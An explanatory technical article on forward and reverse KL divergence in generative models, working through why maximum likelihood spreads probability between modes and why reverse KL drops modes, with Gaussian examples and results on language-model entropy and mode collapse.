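# Forward and reverse KL in generative models: covering modes, seeking modes, and the failures that follow

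## Forward KL, reverse KL and what each requires of a training method

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and much of the training of generative models (programs that produce new text, images or other data resembling a set of examples) is now based on it. The divergence is not symmetric, so measuring from the data's distribution to the model's usually gives a different number than measuring from the model's to the data's. Training can reduce either, and when the model is too simple to match the data exactly, the choice affects which errors it makes. Reducing the divergence from data to model tends to produce a model whose output includes things unlike any real example, while reducing the divergence from model to data tends to produce one that leaves out some of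 what the data contain.

### Distributions, modes and entropy

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. A die has six outcomes. An image generator has one for every picture it could produce, and a language model has one for every text. When outcomes vary continuously, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums, but the formulas below otherwise keep their form.

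The target distribution, p, is the one the model should imitate. It may be the distribution a dataset came from, or one given by a formula, as in some physics problems. The model distribution, q, is the one the trained model samples from. A mode is a region of high probability surrounded by regions of low probability. In a collection of handwritten digits, for example, the 3s and the 7s would be in different modes, with few legible characters in between.

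Training adjusts the model's parameters, and the model family is the set of all distributions those parameters can produce. Gaussians, or bell curves, are a family with two parameters, centre and width. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it can't reproduce a target with two. When no distribution in the family matches the target, the model is called misspecified.

The other ingredient is a measure of surprise. If a distribution gives an outcome the probability p(x), the surprisal of that outcome is −log p(x), which is zero for a certainty and grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution's own samples:

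$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

It measures how spread out the distribution is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of about 0.69 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Cross-entropy mixes two distributions. The samples come from p, but q supplies the probabilities:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x).$$

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the cross-entropy H(p,q) minus the entropy H(p). It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same distribution.

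### The two directions

With the target fixed and the model adjustable, which is the convention that *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) follows, forward KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = H(p,q) - H(p),$$

and reverse KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = H(q,p) - H(q).$$

Forward KL averages log(p/q) over samples from the target p, while reverse KL averages log(q/p) over samples from the model q. Each is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So if the model family contains the target, both directions have the same best model. Their best models can differ only if the family doesn't contain the target.

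Forward KL is the more familiar of the two because maximum likelihood minimises it. Suppose a dataset holds N independent examples from p. The likelihood of a model q is the probability it gives to the whole dataset, which is the product of the N values q(x). Taking the logarithm and dividing by N turns this product into an average, so maximum likelihood picks the q with the highest average log q(x) over the data. As the dataset grows, this average approaches −H(p,q), so raising it lowers the cross-entropy H(p,q). Forward KL equals H(p,q) − H(p), and H(p) does not depend on the model, so forward KL falls by the same amount as the cross-entropy.

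Reverse KL is the reverse cross-entropy H(q,p) minus the entropy H(q), and both terms depend on the model q. The cross-entropy is small when the model's samples are probable under the target p, while subtracting the entropy favors models that spread out their probability. *Variational objectives and KL Divergence*, a set of course notes, describes how a Gaussian model usually settles on one mode and widens to cover as much of it as it can without putting probability in implausible places. Without the entropy term, the best model would produce the single most probable outcome every time.

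We can check all this by hand with a three-outcome target, p = (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), which has two modes with a gap between them. Suppose only two models are available. Model A, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), spreads its probability evenly, including over the gap. Model B, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), puts nearly all of its probability on the first mode.

| Model | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
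| A, spread evenly | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| B, nearly all on one mode | 1.58 | 0.63 |

A fits the target better by forward KL, and B fits it better by reverse KL. B gives the third outcome a probability of 0.01 where the target has 0.49, which contributes 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01), or about 1.91 nats, to forward KL. B's total is lower than this because the first outcome, where B exceeds the target, contributes −0.34. In reverse KL the neglected mode has a weight of only 0.01 and contributes −0.04. A puts a third of its probability on the gap, an outcome that the target gives 0.02, and this contributes 0.94 nats to reverse KL. In forward KL that outcome has a weight of only 0.02, so it contributes little.

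Reverse KL is cross-entropy minus entropy, which is 1.78 − 1.10 for A and 0.75 − 0.11 for B. A model C that always produces the first outcome, (1, 0, 0), has the lowest reverse cross-entropy of the three, 0.71. But its entropy is zero, so its reverse KL is also 0.71, the highest of the three. Its forward KL is infinite because it assigns zero probability to outcomes that the target produces.

The result for reverse KL is close and depends on how little probability the target puts in the gap. With a target of (0.485, 0.03, 0.485), reverse KL is about 0.55 for A and 0.64 for B, so both directions favour A. Reverse KL therefore tends to be mode-seeking, but only under certain conditions.

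### What each direction needs

The formulas look interchangeable, but in most applications only one of them is usable, because the weights decide where the samples must come from.

To minimise forward KL, a training method draws examples from the target, computes log q(x) for each, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average. It never needs the value of p(x). Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* that one can therefore minimise forward KL without knowing its value. The training loss equals forward KL plus the constant H(p), which nobody can compute without the target's density. A loss of 2 nats might mean a perfect model of a varied target or a poor model of a simple one, so the loss is useful mainly for comparing models of the same data. The method does require a model that can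 compute the probability it assigns to an example. Language models that predict one word at a time do this easily, but for some other kinds of generative model the calculation takes a lot of computation or is infeasible.

Reverse KL uses samples from the model, so they are always available. But the method also has to evaluate log p(x) at each sample, and the sample is usually not in any dataset, so the target has to be a function that the method can evaluate anywhere.

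Training with reverse KL requires knowing the target density p(x) only up to a constant factor. Suppose the available function is c·p(x), where c is an unknown positive constant. Then the average of log q(x) − log(c·p(x)) over the model's samples equals reverse KL minus log c. The extra term is the same for every model, so it drops out of the gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters). *KL for ML*, a set of lecture slides from Introduction to Machine Learning, proves this. The result is useful in Bayesian statistics, where the posterior distribution (what one should believe about unknown quantities after seeing the data) is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. Both factors are often easy to compute, but the constant that makes their product sum to one is often infeasible to compute.

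A dataset supplies neither the density nor anything proportional to it. One might try to use the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N examples a probability of 1/N and everything else zero. But almost every sample from a smooth model of images falls on a picture outside the dataset, where this "target" is zero, and the reverse KL is infinite whatever the parameters are. A collection of photographs shows what probable pictures look like without giving a way to compute how probable a new one is. (Some methods in trajectory forecasting, molecular simulation and image generation build a substitute for the missing density.)

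| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples from | the target | the model |
| Value needed from the target | none | p(x), up to a constant factor |
| Value needed from the model | log q(x) at the target's samples | log q(x) at its own samples |
| A plain dataset is enough | yes | no |

Reverse KL is further complicated by the fact that changing the parameters changes which samples the model produces as well as the probabilities it gives them, so the gradient has to account for both effects. For continuous outcomes, the usual remedy is the reparameterisation trick, which writes each sample as a function of the parameters and random noise from a fixed distribution, then differentiates through that function. When a target allows both sampling and evaluation, Dax and colleagues consider forward KL the better choice in most cases because training is more stable. However, forward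 KL can also be unstable, because the gradient becomes enormous at a training example to which the model gives almost no probability. They therefore advise starting from a q broad enough to cover the whole target.

### Older names for the same contrast

The contrast between forward and reverse KL is older than modern generative models. It comes from approximate inference, where q is a simpler stand-in for a posterior p that is too complicated to work with. Unlike with a dataset, the formula for p is known up to a constant but samples are hard to get, so reverse KL was the natural default.

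In 2000, Frey, Patrascu and colleagues objected to that default in *Sequentially fitting "inclusive" trees for inference in noisy-OR networks*, using an example from medical diagnosis. The target was the probability of each combination of diseases given a patient's symptoms, and its modes were competing explanations of those symptoms. An approximation that keeps only one explanation gives false negatives, missing diseases the patient has. They preferred what they called an "inclusive" approximation, which covers all the modes but also admits some implausible combinations, and built one by minimising forward KL one symptom at a time. On 30 simulated networks of roughly 600 diseases each, a doctor working down their ranking would have reached the truly most probable diseases sooner than with either of two other approximate methods. Neither of those methods fitted the same model by reverse KL,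 so the experiment supports the inclusive method as a whole more than it isolates the effect of using forward KL.

Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, took the word "inclusive" from them and contrasted it with "exclusive". His larger point was that mean-field inference methods minimise exclusive KL, while belief propagation minimises inclusive KL. He also called exclusive KL "zero-forcing", since p(x) = 0 forces q(x) = 0. Bishop's 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* pairs this with "zero-avoiding" for inclusive KL, under which q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x) is.

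Forward KL is inclusive, zero-avoiding and mode-covering, and reverse KL is exclusive, zero-forcing and mode-seeking. Readers should still check the formula, because sources use these terms differently. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* uses "reverse" for KL(p‖q), the opposite of current practice, because KL(q‖p) comes first in its chapter on inference. The slides of Introduction to Machine Learning call reverse KL "zero-avoiding", perhaps because a model trained that way avoids the places where the target is near zero. A blog post, Graduate Descent's *KL-Divergence as an Objective Function*, gives a mnemonic from Philip Resnik that depends only on the order of the arguments: "When the truth comes first, you get the whole truth". The same post lists a normalised p as a requirement of KL(p‖q), which is relevant when one has a formula for p and no samples, but not when training on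 a dataset.

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, applied the contrast to models of text and images. He argued that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective when a model's only purpose is to produce realistic samples. He assumed that a person views samples one at a time, has learned the true distribution of natural images or sentences, and finds a sample worse the more surprising it is. Average quality then depends on the reverse cross-entropy H(q,p). Since a model could minimise this by always producing the single most probable output, Huszár subtracted the model's entropy to keep some diversity, which gives reverse KL.

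Both assumptions are idealisations, and the paper tests neither on human viewers. A viewer who sees one sample at a time cannot notice a lack of variety, so the entropy term comes from a separate wish for diversity. That wish does not determine the term's weight, and the objective is reverse KL only when the weight is exactly one.

Huszár recognised that reverse KL is impractical as an objective when only a dataset is available. He proposed using a divergence intermediate between the two KLs, which can be approximated by adversarial training, where a generator is trained against a classifier that tries to detect its output. He noted that either direction of KL recovers the true distribution given enough data and a flexible enough model. Under severe misspecification, however, he expected models trained by maximum likelihood to overgeneralise, reproducing the behaviour found in the data and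 adding some that never occurs there.

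## Why maximum likelihood puts probability between modes

Huszár expected maximum likelihood to overgeneralise, and it does so even in the simplest misspecified problem, where the target has two peaks and the model has one. This is the standard example, partly because one can work out nearly every number in it by hand.

### One Gaussian for two modes

Let the target be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and +3, and let the model family be all single Gaussians with mean m and variance s². Minimising forward KL means minimising the cross-entropy, which here is

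$$H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[(x-m)^2]}{2s^2},$$

where the expectation runs over samples from the target. Whatever the width, this is smallest when m equals the target's mean, which is 0. The expectation is then 1 + 9 = 10, the variance inside each mode plus the squared distance from each mode to the centre. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = 10. So the best model under forward KL has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.16.

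| Region | Target | Best Gaussian under forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between −1 and 1 | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| From 1 to 5 on either side | 95.4% | 63.8% |
| Beyond 5 on either side | 2.3% | 11.4% |

The model's density peaks at 0, where the target's density is lowest between its two modes, and is about 28 times the target's density there. The model also puts too much probability outside the two modes, so the excess between them is only part of the over-dispersion.

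This solution is a case of moment matching. Minka derives the rule for exponential families, which are sets of distributions whose log density is a weighted sum of fixed features of x. The member with the lowest forward KL has the same average feature values as the target. A Gaussian's features are x and x², so the fit matches only the target's mean and variance. A target with one broad hump, the same mean and a variance of 10 would give the same model as our target with two narrow humps. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (Zhang, Bird et al., 2019) calls a misspecified model like this one "under-powered".

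The same thing happens with discrete variables. In another of Minka's examples, two binary variables are both 0 with probability 1/4 and both 1 with probability 3/4. In the model, the variables must be independent. Minimising forward KL then gives each variable its correct marginal distribution, so each is 1 with probability 3/4. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/16 for (0, 0), 9/16 for (1, 1) and 3/16 for each of the mixed pairs. The mixed pairs never occur in the target, but they make up 37.5% of the model's samples.

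### What stray samples cost

A narrow Gaussian centred on +3 with variance 1, close to the one that minimises reverse KL, puts almost no probability in the gap near 0. But its forward KL is 8.31 nats, against 0.46 for the broad Gaussian. It is this high because half of the target's samples come from the mode at −3, where the narrow Gaussian's density is about 15 billionths of its peak.

We can find the cost of the opposite error exactly. Suppose a model sends a fraction e of its samples to places the target never visits and is otherwise right. Then q(x) = (1 − e)p(x) wherever the target has any probability, so the ratio p/q is 1/(1 − e) at every sample from the target, and

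$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = -\log(1-e).$$

The formula doesn't depend on where samples outside the target's support fall. The penalty is the same for a garbled image and a nearly perfect one if the target gives both zero probability.

For comparison, suppose a mode holds 10% of the target's probability and the model assigns it less, but matches the target's relative probabilities within the mode and outside it.

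| Error | Forward KL (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 10% of samples astray | 0.105 |
| 50% of samples astray | 0.69 |
| 99% of samples astray | 4.61 |
| A 10% mode has probability 0.1% | 0.37 |
| A 10% mode has probability one in a million | 1.06 |
| A 10% mode has probability zero | infinite |

The penalty for neglecting a mode has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, by about 0.23 nats in this example each time the probability the model gives the mode falls by a factor of ten. The penalty becomes large in the two-Gaussian problem because a Gaussian's density falls quickly away from its centre. In Minka's example, the probability the model gives to impossible pairs accounts for −log(0.625), or 0.47 nats, of the total 0.56. The remaining 0.09 arises because the model makes (1, 1) nine times as likely as (0, 0), when the true ratio is three.

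The row with 99% of samples astray is an example from Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015). Their paper, *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, credits the argument to van den Oord and Dambre. The example mixes a good image model with white noise, so that a sample comes from the good model 1% of the time and is noise otherwise. The mixture's density is at least a hundredth of the good model's density at every image, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, per image, however many pixels the image has. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. A researcher comparing models by likelihood could therefore easily rank the noisy mixture above a competitor with far better samples.

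Theis and colleagues don't conclude that likelihood is a bad measure. When the mixture fills in the missing part of a real photograph, it behaves almost exactly like the good model, because white noise is so unlikely to have produced the visible part. The two differ only when the mixture has to generate pictures from scratch.

The same arithmetic applies to text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen et al., 2019) mixes a language model with uniformly random word sequences. The mixing adds a fixed amount to the loss per sequence, so the increase per word shrinks as the sequence gets longer. If 10% of a model's thousand-word documents consisted entirely of random words, its average loss would rise by about 0.0001 nats per word.

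Forward KL still favors removing noise when a model can do so without increasing the loss elsewhere. Removing it from the mixture, for example, would lower the loss by 4.61 nats. The single Gaussian can't move its probability out of the gap without abandoning a mode. When a model must either produce stray samples or miss a mode, forward KL penalizes the stray samples less.

### How much the model's entropy rises

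The entropy of the best Gaussian is 2.57 nats, while the target's is 2.11. The difference, 0.46, is exactly the forward KL that remains after fitting. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove that the same relation holds for language models:

$$\text{average } H(q) = \text{average } H(p) + \text{average } \mathrm{KL}(p\|q).$$

The averages are over contexts, where a context is the text before the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model must be at a stationary point of forward KL, where small changes in its parameters don't affect the loss to first order. Its final step must also be a softmax. A language model computes a score z(x), called a logit, for every token x in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities, q(x) = exp(z(x))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

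The proof considers what happens if one multiplies every logit by 1 + ε. A small positive ε sharpens the distribution and a negative one flattens it. Training can make this change by rescaling the weights of the last layer, so at a stationary point it must leave the average loss unchanged to first order. In a single context the loss becomes

$$-(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_p[z] + \log\sum_x e^{(1+\varepsilon)z(x)},$$

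and its derivative at ε = 0 is the model's average logit minus the target's, E_q[z] − E_p[z]. Averaged over contexts, this difference must therefore be zero.

Since log q(x) = z(x) − log Z and log Z is the same for every token in a context, log Z cancels when we subtract the average under the target from the average under the model. The average of log q is therefore also the same under both. The negative of this average is the model's entropy when taken under the model and the cross-entropy when taken under the target. So at a stationary point the model's average entropy equals its training loss, and splitting the cross-entropy into H(p) plus KL gives the identity.

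Zucchet and Linderman note that this is moment matching again, with the model's own logits as the feature to match. The argument carries over to Gaussians because rescaling a Gaussian's log density only changes its variance. We can see it working by trying other widths on the two-mode target, with the mean kept at 0:

| Model variance | Entropy (nats) | Cross-entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.22 | 2.72 |
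| 10 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 20 | 2.92 | 2.67 |

When the entropy is below the cross-entropy, widening the model lowers the loss, and when it is above, narrowing does.

The identity doesn't assume that the model is close to the target, but it holds only on average across contexts, so the model may have less entropy than the target in some contexts and more in others. It would hold in every context separately if the model could rescale its logits in one context without affecting the rest.

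### Tests on OLMo 2 and Pythia

Nobody knows the entropy of the distribution of human text, so researchers can test only the version of the identity in which the model's entropy equals its cross-entropy. The result was uncertain in advance because developers usually stop training large models before the loss has fully converged.

Zucchet and Linderman compared entropy with cross-entropy in OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. They measured models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, averaging over about two million tokens for each. After pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, entropy closely matched cross-entropy on the pretraining data. The same was true of the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on their own training data. Larger models had lower cross-entropy and therefore lower entropy.

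They then looked at the OLMo 2 models after supervised finetuning, a shorter phase of maximum likelihood training on example prompts and responses. Entropy matched cross-entropy on the finetuning data but no longer on the pretraining data. The proof gives reason to expect this, since finetuning brings the model to a stationary point for the new data, while rescaling the logits might still reduce the loss on the old data. More surprisingly, the two also matched on the finetuning data before finetuning, which the proof does not guarantee.

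Finetuning lowered entropy everywhere, even though its objective is forward KL. This is consistent with the identity, which compares a model with its target. Responses written for finetuning are much less varied than general text, so a model can have more entropy than its new target and still have less than it started with.

These tests show that training has settled with respect to sharpening and flattening. A perfect model would pass them too, since its KL is zero and its entropy equals its loss. Because the models are imperfect, it follows that they have more entropy than human text, but the size of the excess remains unknown. Zucchet and Linderman interpret the result as showing that pretrained models leak probability outside the data's support, onto tokens that would never appear there in the data. Some leakage is very likely, but the identity alone doesn't show where the extra entropy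 is. A model would also have too much entropy if it gave two good continuations equal probability when one should be much more common.

The averages in the identity also run over contexts taken from real text, so ordinary training does not enforce the match on a model's own output. The match breaks down when a model generates text and conditions on what it has already written. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) used pretrained models with up to 72 billion parameters to continue encyclopedia articles, stories and programs. Entropy per token rose above the loss on human text, and the gap widened as the output got longer. Braverman and colleagues had earlier proved that raising the probability of each whole sequence to a suitable power and renormalising can restore the match. This applies a temperature to the entire sequence, which differs from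 rescaling the logits one token at a time, and computing it exactly requires summing over every possible sequence.

### Three sources of probability in the gaps

Probability can end up between modes for at least three reasons, and only the first is the trade-off in the two-Gaussian example.

**The model family is too simple.** The single Gaussian and Minka's independent variables are examples. Large language models are far more flexible, but they have limits of the same kind. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses the last layer, which turns a list of h numbers summarising the context into logits for a vocabulary of d tokens. If each context has k equally likely next tokens, the number of contexts the layer can store is roughly proportional to hd/k, so a context with ten possible continuations takes up about ten times as much capacity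 as one with a single continuation. Even with ideal summaries from the rest of the network, h must be at least 2k for the layer to represent every possible set of k tokens exactly. Misspecification is therefore worst where the target is most varied, and a bigger model reduces it.

**The training data can contain errors that the model has to cover.** If 1% of the points in a dataset are recording errors near 0, then the distribution the data came from, p, has 1% of its probability there. Someone who knows what the data should contain would expect a gap near 0, but p has a small mode there. A model trained by maximum likelihood has to cover that mode, because the loss is infinite if any training example has zero likelihood. A more flexible model would reproduce the errors more faithfully, so the remedy is cleaner data.

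Rare but legitimate items cause a related difficulty. In a simplified setting, Cao and colleagues calculate how often a model that has memorised its training tokens will emit one that appeared only once in training. They assume that the i-th most common token has probability proportional to 1/i^α, and find that the chance falls with the number m of training tokens as m^(1/α − 1). For a collection of stories they measured α at about 1.11, so ten times as much data reduces the chance by only about a fifth. For computer code, with α = 1.5, the same increase reduces it by about half. Larger datasets keep bringing in new items that appear only once, and a single appearance gives a model little evidence of whether a word is an uncommon term or a typing mistake.

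A softmax never outputs zero, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive. Every token therefore keeps some probability in every context, whatever the training objective. Forward KL also gives little incentive to remove the last of the probability on wrong tokens. If that probability is e, it adds −log(1 − e) to the loss, which is about e when e is small. Zucchet and colleagues calculate how fast this stray probability shrinks in an idealised case with one context, k equally likely continuations and a large vocabulary. Late in training, it is about k/t, where t is the training time. Halving it therefore requires doubling the training time, and at any given time a context with ten continuations has ten times as much stray probability as a context with one.

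Even a small probability of drawing an implausible token matters in long text. As an illustration, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the model is then practically certain to draw at least one (the probability is 1 − 0.97^500), after which it has to continue from a context unlike its training data. At 0.1% per step, the probability is still 39%, although this adds only 0.001 nats per token to the forward KL. At about 0.9% per step, the increase is 4.61 nats over 500 tokens and only 1% of samples are clean, both the same as in the white-noise example.

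## Why reverse KL concentrates on some modes and drops others

In the white-noise example of Theis and colleagues, forward KL rises by at most 4.61 nats when 99% of a model's samples are noise. Reverse KL is also 4.61 nats when a model omits 99% of the target and reproduces the remaining 1% exactly. To see why, we again fit a single Gaussian to the equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and +3.

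### One Gaussian on two modes

There is no closed-form solution this time, but we can calculate reverse KL for any candidate as cross-entropy minus entropy:

| Model | Reverse cross-entropy | Entropy | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 2.11 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| Mean 0, variance 7.5 | 3.27 | 2.43 | 0.84 |
| Mean 0, variance 10 (best under forward KL) | 3.51 | 2.57 | 0.94 |

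The narrow Gaussian has a reverse KL of almost exactly log 2. Nearly all its samples fall in the mode at +3, where the target's density is half the model's because the other half of the target's probability is in the mode at −3. So log(q/p) is about log 2 at nearly every sample, and the region around −3 contributes almost nothing to the average. The broad Gaussian has more entropy, which lowers its reverse KL, but a quarter of its samples land between −1 and 1, where the target has little probability.

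A Gaussian at −3 does just as well as one at +3, so reverse KL has two equally good minima, and where training starts determines which one it reaches. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through the same kind of example and describes the forward KL solution as typically a local maximum or saddle point of reverse KL. For this target it is neither, because the gradient there is not zero and narrowing the Gaussian lowers the loss. Training that started there and followed the exact gradient would shrink the variance from 10 to about 7.5, then stop in a third, shallower minimum that still covers both modes. So even in a problem with two parameters, training may not find the best solution under the objective.

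### The price of a dropped mode

The log 2 is a case of a general rule for modes that don't overlap. Suppose mode j holds a share π_j of the target's probability, and p_j is the target restricted to that mode and rescaled to add up to one. Within the mode, p(x) = π_j p_j(x). If all the model's samples fall there, log(q/p) equals log(q/p_j) − log π_j at every one of them, and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|p_j) - \log \pi_j.$$

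*CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves that when a model covers only one mode, its reverse KL is its misfit to that mode minus the log of the mode's weight. This value does not depend on what the other modes look like or how many there are.

The same reasoning applies to a model that keeps several modes. If it omits modes with total weight w and matches the target on the remaining modes up to normalization, its density there is 1/(1 − w) times the target's, so its reverse KL is −log(1 − w). Swapping p and q gives the corresponding result for forward KL, which is −log(1 − e) when a fraction e of the model's samples fall where the target has no density and the rest follow the target.

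| Error | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omits modes holding 1% of the target | infinite | 0.01 |
| Omits modes holding 10% | infinite | 0.105 |
| Omits modes holding 50% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 1% of samples where the target is zero | 0.01 | infinite |
| 10% of samples where the target is zero | 0.105 | infinite |

Dropping a mode with 1% of the target's probability therefore raises the reverse KL by about 0.01 nats, so the best fit omits the mode if covering it would add more than that elsewhere. Suppose a smooth model could cover the mode only by also putting 0.3% of its samples in a gap that holds a millionth of the target's probability. Those samples would add about 0.021 nats, so dropping the mode gives a lower reverse KL. Under forward KL, the same samples would add only 0.003 nats, and the best fit would keep the mode.

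### Heavy modes and close modes

As Minka points out, the mode that reverse KL favors depends on each mode's mass, meaning the total probability it holds, and not on the height of its peak, as people sometimes say. For example, a target might have a narrow mode with weight 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1, far from a wide mode with weight 0.6 and standard deviation 1. The narrow mode is nearly seven times as tall, but a Gaussian can fit either mode almost perfectly, so only the weights affect the reverse KL. It is 0.92 nats when the Gaussian fits the narrow mode and 0.51 nats when it fits the wide one.

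This depends on the model being able to fit either mode. If its standard deviation were fixed at 0.1, the misfit to the wide mode would be 1.81 nats and the total 2.32, so minimizing reverse KL would place the model on the tall mode instead.

Reverse KL also doesn't always choose between modes. With the two means at ±2, the target still has a clear dip, and its density at 0 is about a quarter of its density at the peaks. A Gaussian that matches one mode now has a reverse KL of 0.63 nats, while the best Gaussian centred at 0, with a variance of about 4.2, has a reverse KL of only 0.23 nats. By my calculation, matching a single mode becomes better once the means are farther out than about ±2.8.

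 The gap has to be that wide before leaving out half of the target becomes cheaper than filling it.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence*, show the same effect by adding noise. Their target has two narrow modes at ±3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a single Gaussian fitted by reverse KL covers only one of them. When they add enough Gaussian noise to both the target and the model, the modes merge and the best fit covers both.

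When the target is a row of 100 identical Gaussians forming a plateau, the single Gaussian that minimises reverse KL is much wider than any one of them. With neighbouring means one standard deviation apart, the reverse KL is about 3.2 nats for a Gaussian as wide as one component and about 0.4 nats for one 17 times as wide. Minka suggests that the best single Gaussian for this target is only as wide as one component, which is true for some of the other divergences in his paper but not for reverse KL.

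### Minka's two variables

Minka's example with two binary variables that always agree, here called x and y, has no distances or widths, so it shows the choice between modes in its barest form. Here are the best independent models under both directions:

| (x, y) | Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3/16 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3/16 | 0 |
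| (1, 1) | 3/4 | 9/16 | 3/4 |

(The last column adds up to 3/4 because Minka also lets the model's total probability vary. An ordinary distribution would have a 1 in that cell.)

Reverse KL is infinite unless the model gives both mixed pairs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), probability zero. In an independent model, the probability of (0, 1) is the probability that x is 0 times the probability that y is 1, so one of these factors must be zero, and likewise for (1, 0). Only two models satisfy both conditions. In one, both variables are always 1, and the reverse KL is −log(3/4) ≈ 0.29 nats. In the other, both are always 0, and the reverse KL is −log(1/4) ≈ 1.39 nats. Each is a local minimum, and every model between them has infinite reverse KL, so a method that improves the model in small steps can't get from the worse one to the better one.

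The variable y is a copy of x, so it adds no information. A model of x alone would match x's probabilities exactly under either direction of KL. When y is included, the reverse KL solution assigns probability 1 to x = 1.

### Why training doesn't find a missing mode

So far the model has dropped modes because it couldn't represent them all. Suppose instead that it can match each of two equally heavy modes exactly, and that training only has to find the probability r that it gives to the second one. The best value is 1/2 in both directions. Let a be the logit of r, so that r = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The derivative of forward KL with respect to a is r − 1/2, and the derivative of reverse KL is

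$$r(1-r)\log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

| Probability r on the second mode | Forward KL gradient | Reverse KL gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.001 | −0.50 | −0.0069 |
| one in a million | −0.50 | −0.000014 |

Both gradients have the right sign, but the reverse KL gradient vanishes as r, the model's probability on the mode, approaches zero, because reverse KL also weights the mode by r in its average.

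In practice, training makes this worse by estimating the gradient from a batch of samples. If r is one in a million and each batch has 1,000 samples, only about one batch in a thousand contains a sample from the second mode. Samples from the first mode don't help, because the reparameterisation trick uses the slope of log p at each sample, and near +3 in our Gaussian example that slope is almost the same as it would be without the mode at −3.

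A model can also reinforce an early accident. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* describes this in a 24 by 24 grid of interacting magnetic spins at low temperature. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) reports that a sampler trained on its own output quickly fell into one mode and that further training on that output strengthened it. (Whether reverse KL also accounts for lost variety in generative adversarial networks is a separate matter.)

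The loss doesn't reveal dropped modes either, because with an unnormalised target it equals reverse KL only up to an unknown constant. Some standard checks also miss them. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) reports results for one such check, the effective sample size, which is close to 1 when the ratio p/q is nearly constant over the model's samples. On a target with eight modes in 16 dimensions, a model equal to a single mode scored about 0.99 while missing 87% of the probability. Models that Xu trained by reverse KL and that held two of the eight modes scored between 0.91 and 0.97, with 78% to 87% missing. These high scores follow from the formula for dropped modes, since p/q is constant wherever such a model has samples.

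### Collapse in models that can represent every mode

If a model is flexible enough to represent p, reverse KL reaches its minimum of zero at q = p, where q covers every mode. A q that drops modes has a higher reverse KL, so when such a model collapses, training has failed to reach the minimum.

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, isolated this failure by making the model the same kind of distribution as the target. Both were mixtures of two Gaussians, each with variance 1 in every direction. The target's means lay on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance R. They trained the model by following the gradient of reverse KL and found that it could collapse in two ways.

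In one, the model's weights were fixed at their true values and only the means were trained. Below a critical value of R, the model always ended up with one component on each side. Above it, there was also a stable solution in which both components lean towards the same target mode. When R is large, the result depends mainly on whether the components start on the same side or on opposite sides, so restarting from different random initial positions is a workable remedy when the number of dimensions is moderate.

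The other way occurs when the weights are trained too. Both components first move towards the same mode. Once one of them matches it, the other's weight falls. The gradient on a component's mean is proportional to its weight, so this second component slows down before reaching the other mode. If the modes are close enough, it eventually recovers. The estimated delay grows like e^(R²), so going from R = 2 to R = 3 would multiply it by about 150. Beyond a critical separation, the component never recovers.

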